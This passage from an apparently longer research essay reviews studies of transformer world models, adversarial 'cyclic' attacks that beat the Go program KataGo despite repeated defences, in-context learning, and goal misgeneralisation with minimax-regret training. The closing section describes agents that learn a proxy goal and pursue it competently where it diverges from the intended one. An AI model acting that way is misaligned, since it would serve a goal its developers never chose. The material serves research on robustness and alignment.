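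Beckmann and colleagues then strengthened the signal for the true position after every move. The share of test routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score on the test with two routes to the same intersection rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The success rate on their version of the adversarial detour test rose from 63% to 72%. These improvements support the explanation, but most of the failures under detours remained.

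The test with two routes was especially hard to interpret. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and in every pair the network correctly represented both routes as ending at the same intersection, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. The difficulty came from how long and strange the routes became with the continuations added. When the researchers kept the first part of each route fixed and lengthened the continuations, the average score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

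*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* had already raised a similar concern about the original evaluation. That 2025 paper changed the test pairs so that none required planning over longer distances than in training, because a planning failure might otherwise look like an incoherent map. It also used a network with about as many parameters as the smaller of Vafa and colleagues' two types, but with 48 layers instead of 12. It reported that the extra depth substantially improved performance, so the original network's design may explain part of the failure.

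The dispute is partly about how to test for a world model. If researchers infer the map from the network's routes alone and require it to fit every route, a few clusters of errors will produce many false streets. Looking inside the network may reveal an accurate map despite those errors. The random-walk network's failure under adversarial conditions was therefore poor evidence that it lacked a world model.

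### When ordinary success hides a poor map

Even in the reanalysis, the networks trained on shortest routes and on noisy versions of those routes lacked a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the current position with at least 90% accuracy for only 13% and 17% of intersections, respectively, and their decoder for the next intersection was right in 24% and 12% of cases. Both networks did have a working goal compass. Both also almost always produced valid routes under ordinary conditions, so they are the clearest example here of good average performance without a good map.

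However, Vafa and colleagues had trained their own decoder on the same kinds of network, and it found the current intersection in 91% and 92% of cases. The two measurements are hard to compare because the decoders worked differently, and because one measurement is the share of all examples while the other is the share of intersections that pass a high threshold. A network might contain enough information to work out where a taxi is without representing each intersection in a form that it can use reliably.

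In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how networks learn new tasks, on the premise that a network with a world model should use it to generalise from a few examples. They trained one network to predict the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. A program that searches for formulas found a different nonsensical law of gravity in the network's answers for each of five samples of solar systems.

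The training task may not have required the missing knowledge, which makes this a less clear case of prediction without understanding than it appears. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. A network that only had to predict orbits therefore had little use for a planet's mass and little chance of inferring it. Similarly, in the theorems, a policy can be optimal for myopic goals without encoding any transition probability.

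The results for the board game Othello have a similar explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict legal moves, then trained one of them further to report the whole board. The board it reported was often wrong but frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. More generally, the networks tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both.

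Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the random-walk taxi network. For 91% of intersections, the representation was closer to the average for intersections with the same legal moves than to any other group's average. But the network also distinguished individual intersections. The grouping made it more robust, because when it confused two intersections, the move it produced was usually legal at both. So the grouping that Vafa and colleagues observed in Othello does not by itself show that a network lacks a more detailed model.

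### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Opponents of Go programs can learn from thousands of games which mistakes a program is likely to make. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained this way against KataGo, a very strong open-source program. The opponent won 973 of 1,000 games, even though KataGo was using 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how many positions it explores before choosing.

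*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) notes that the opponent loses to human amateurs. If a competent amateur can beat it in nearly every game, the best achievable success rate against it is close to 1, so KataGo's rate of 2.7% gives a regret of about 0.97. Yet KataGo's average performance against ordinary opponents is superhuman.

The attack is called cyclic because the opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups and then captures the ring. KataGo seems to misjudge how vulnerable the ring is. Human players can learn to use the attack, and they can easily teach novices to defend against it.

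KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. A version from May 2023, using 600 visits, lost none of its 400 games against the original attacker. But after the researchers trained the attacker further, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng and colleagues repeated this with later versions of KataGo and tried two further defences. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes a board by combining information from neighbouring points, with a transformer, in case the convolutional design was to blame. In each case, they then trained a new attacker against the defended program:

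| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used some kind of ring. The program trained for nine rounds rarely lost to its earlier attackers when it had at least a modest amount of search, but training the final attacker took only about a quarter as much computation as training the program. The researchers also found another kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

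These results suggest that the defended programs learned to recognise particular rings without learning a general concept of one. To a human player, the rings differ only slightly and the correct defence is about equally hard to find. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet the positions that would expose its mistake. The convolutional design is an unlikely cause, since the transformer failed too.

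The newest program in their study dates from May 2024, so their results do not show how vulnerable Go programs were in 2025 or 2026. The researchers thought a full defence might be possible if programs trained on a much larger and more varied set of attacks, or if they kept learning while an attacker probed them. The second idea would change the problem, because every attacker in the study trained against a fixed program.

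The most important fact about KataGo for the agent-structure conjecture is that its programmers built in a search process, so nobody needs to infer one. KataGo explores a tree of possible continuations, using the exact rules of Go to work out how each move changes the board. A neural network estimates which continuations look promising and who is likely to win. KataGo therefore has both a search process and an accurate model of how moves change the board. But it misjudges certain positions, and the tree is far too large to search thoroughly enough to correct every error.

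More search helps in some cases. One attacker beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program used 512 visits, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. But another attacker still won more than half of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

A system may therefore still search even if an adversary can reliably beat it. The conjecture doesn't imply otherwise, since it says that robust success implies structure, not the converse. But the example shows a drawback of the stricter premises. An averaged premise would cover KataGo, but a theorem that required low regret against every opponent would not apply to it, even though KataGo has the structure that the conjecture predicts.

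### Same objective, more varied experience

If average and worst-case performance differ so easily, it matters whether training a system differently would change what it learns. All three taxi networks learned to predict the next item in a sequence, with the same measure of average error, but only the one trained on random walks formed an accurate map of intersections and streets.

One explanation is that shortest routes mostly follow a few efficient paths, which a network can predict without learning what would happen after a wrong turn. A random walk may take any street from any intersection, so predicting legal moves is much harder without tracking the taxi's position.

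However, the random-walk network was also much larger than the network trained on shortest routes, and it was trained on 91 million routes rather than 2.9 million. The network trained on noisy shortest routes is a better comparison because it was the same size as the random-walk network and was trained on 31 million routes. Its map was about as bad as the smaller network's, which suggests that the variety of routes mattered more than their number or the network's size. But it was still trained on only a third as many routes as the random-walk network.

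Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello in 2024, when they compared a network trained on championship games with one trained on artificially generated games. The network trained on generated games did well on both of their tests with longer continuations, and it played almost perfectly legal games even when they interfered with its moves. The network trained on championship games did poorly on the tests and failed as soon as they interfered. Expert players avoid most of the legal moves in a position, so their games may provide little evidence about what happens after unusual moves.

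Changing the training objective can also help. Next-latent prediction, described in a 2025 paper, trains transformers to predict their own next internal state in addition to the next item. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, both trained on random walks, adding this objective raised a decoder's accuracy at identifying the next intersection from 82% to 95%. The better map made little difference to performance under detours, where the success rate rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

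### From memorised tasks to a general method

In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues studied how much variety is enough, using a simpler kind of task. They gave a transformer a series of examples, each consisting of eight numbers and a result. The result was a weighted sum of the eight numbers plus random noise, and the weights stayed the same throughout a series. The transformer had to predict each result from the examples before it. During training, the weights came from a fixed list of tasks, and the researchers varied the list's length.

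When the list of training tasks was short, the transformers behaved as if they had memorised the tasks and used the examples to identify the current one. They did well on tasks from the list and badly on new ones. Once the list exceeded roughly 2^14 (about 16,000) tasks, they behaved like ridge regression, a statistical method that estimates the weights directly from the examples. They then did about as well on new tasks as on those from the list.

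This is surprising under an averaged premise. The training criterion was average error on tasks from the list, and no method has a lower average error on those tasks than ideal memorisation, which fully uses the fact that the weights must come from the list. Its advantage over the general method is small when there are many tasks, but something other than average performance must still have favoured the general method.

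One likely explanation is the amount of storage that memorisation needs. Memorising 2^14 tasks with eight weights each means storing about 131,000 numbers, none of which the general method needs. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) explains such results by a trade-off between how well each method fits the training data and how complex it is. It also explains why some transformers learn the general method first and then drift back towards memorisation as training continues, which takes longer when there are more tasks. The threshold may therefore depend on when training stops as well as on the number of tasks.

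The experiment fits the earlier argument that a competence premise needs a limit on size. The transformers learned a formula for estimating eight weights, and the formula works on tasks they have never seen. But it need not involve predicting the consequences of actions or comparing plans, so the experiment supports a conclusion about general methods, not about agents in particular.

### Training for the worst case

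More varied training still optimises average performance. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training directly for low worst-case regret. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that coincides with the intended one during training, then competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 of 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner has an average regret of at most 0.001, so training that tolerates an average regret of 0.01 could easily produce it. Its worst-case regret is 1, because it goes to an empty corner in the remaining maze. Training that kept regret low in every maze would have to produce a mouse that looks for the cheese.

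Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the wrong goal and the right one rarely conflict during training, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can still come close to the best average performance. Under the paper's assumptions, such a policy cannot come close to the lowest possible worst-case regret. The reason is the same as in the conversion from average to worst-case bounds.

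One set of grid-world experiments compared two ways of choosing training environments. The standard method draws them at random from a fixed distribution. The alternative searches for environments where the agent's regret seems high and trains on those more often, which roughly approximates a least favourable distribution. Agents trained with the standard method learned the wrong goal when it rarely conflicted with the intended one. The alternative was more robust, although it did not always find a policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

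Such methods have to estimate regret, usually without knowing how well the best possible policy would do. If the estimate is poor, the search for difficult environments may concentrate on the wrong ones. The nine-round defence in Go had a related problem, because the program could learn only from the attacks its training partner found.

The mouse example also suggests a limit to what we can learn about internal structure from this research. A mouse that always goes to the top left corner may know the layout of every maze and plan its route perfectly. Training for the worst case would then change which goal it pursues, while its world model and search process could stay the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured their agents' behavior, so their results support the claim that minimax training changes the goal an agent acts on, but don't show whether it also produces a better world model.
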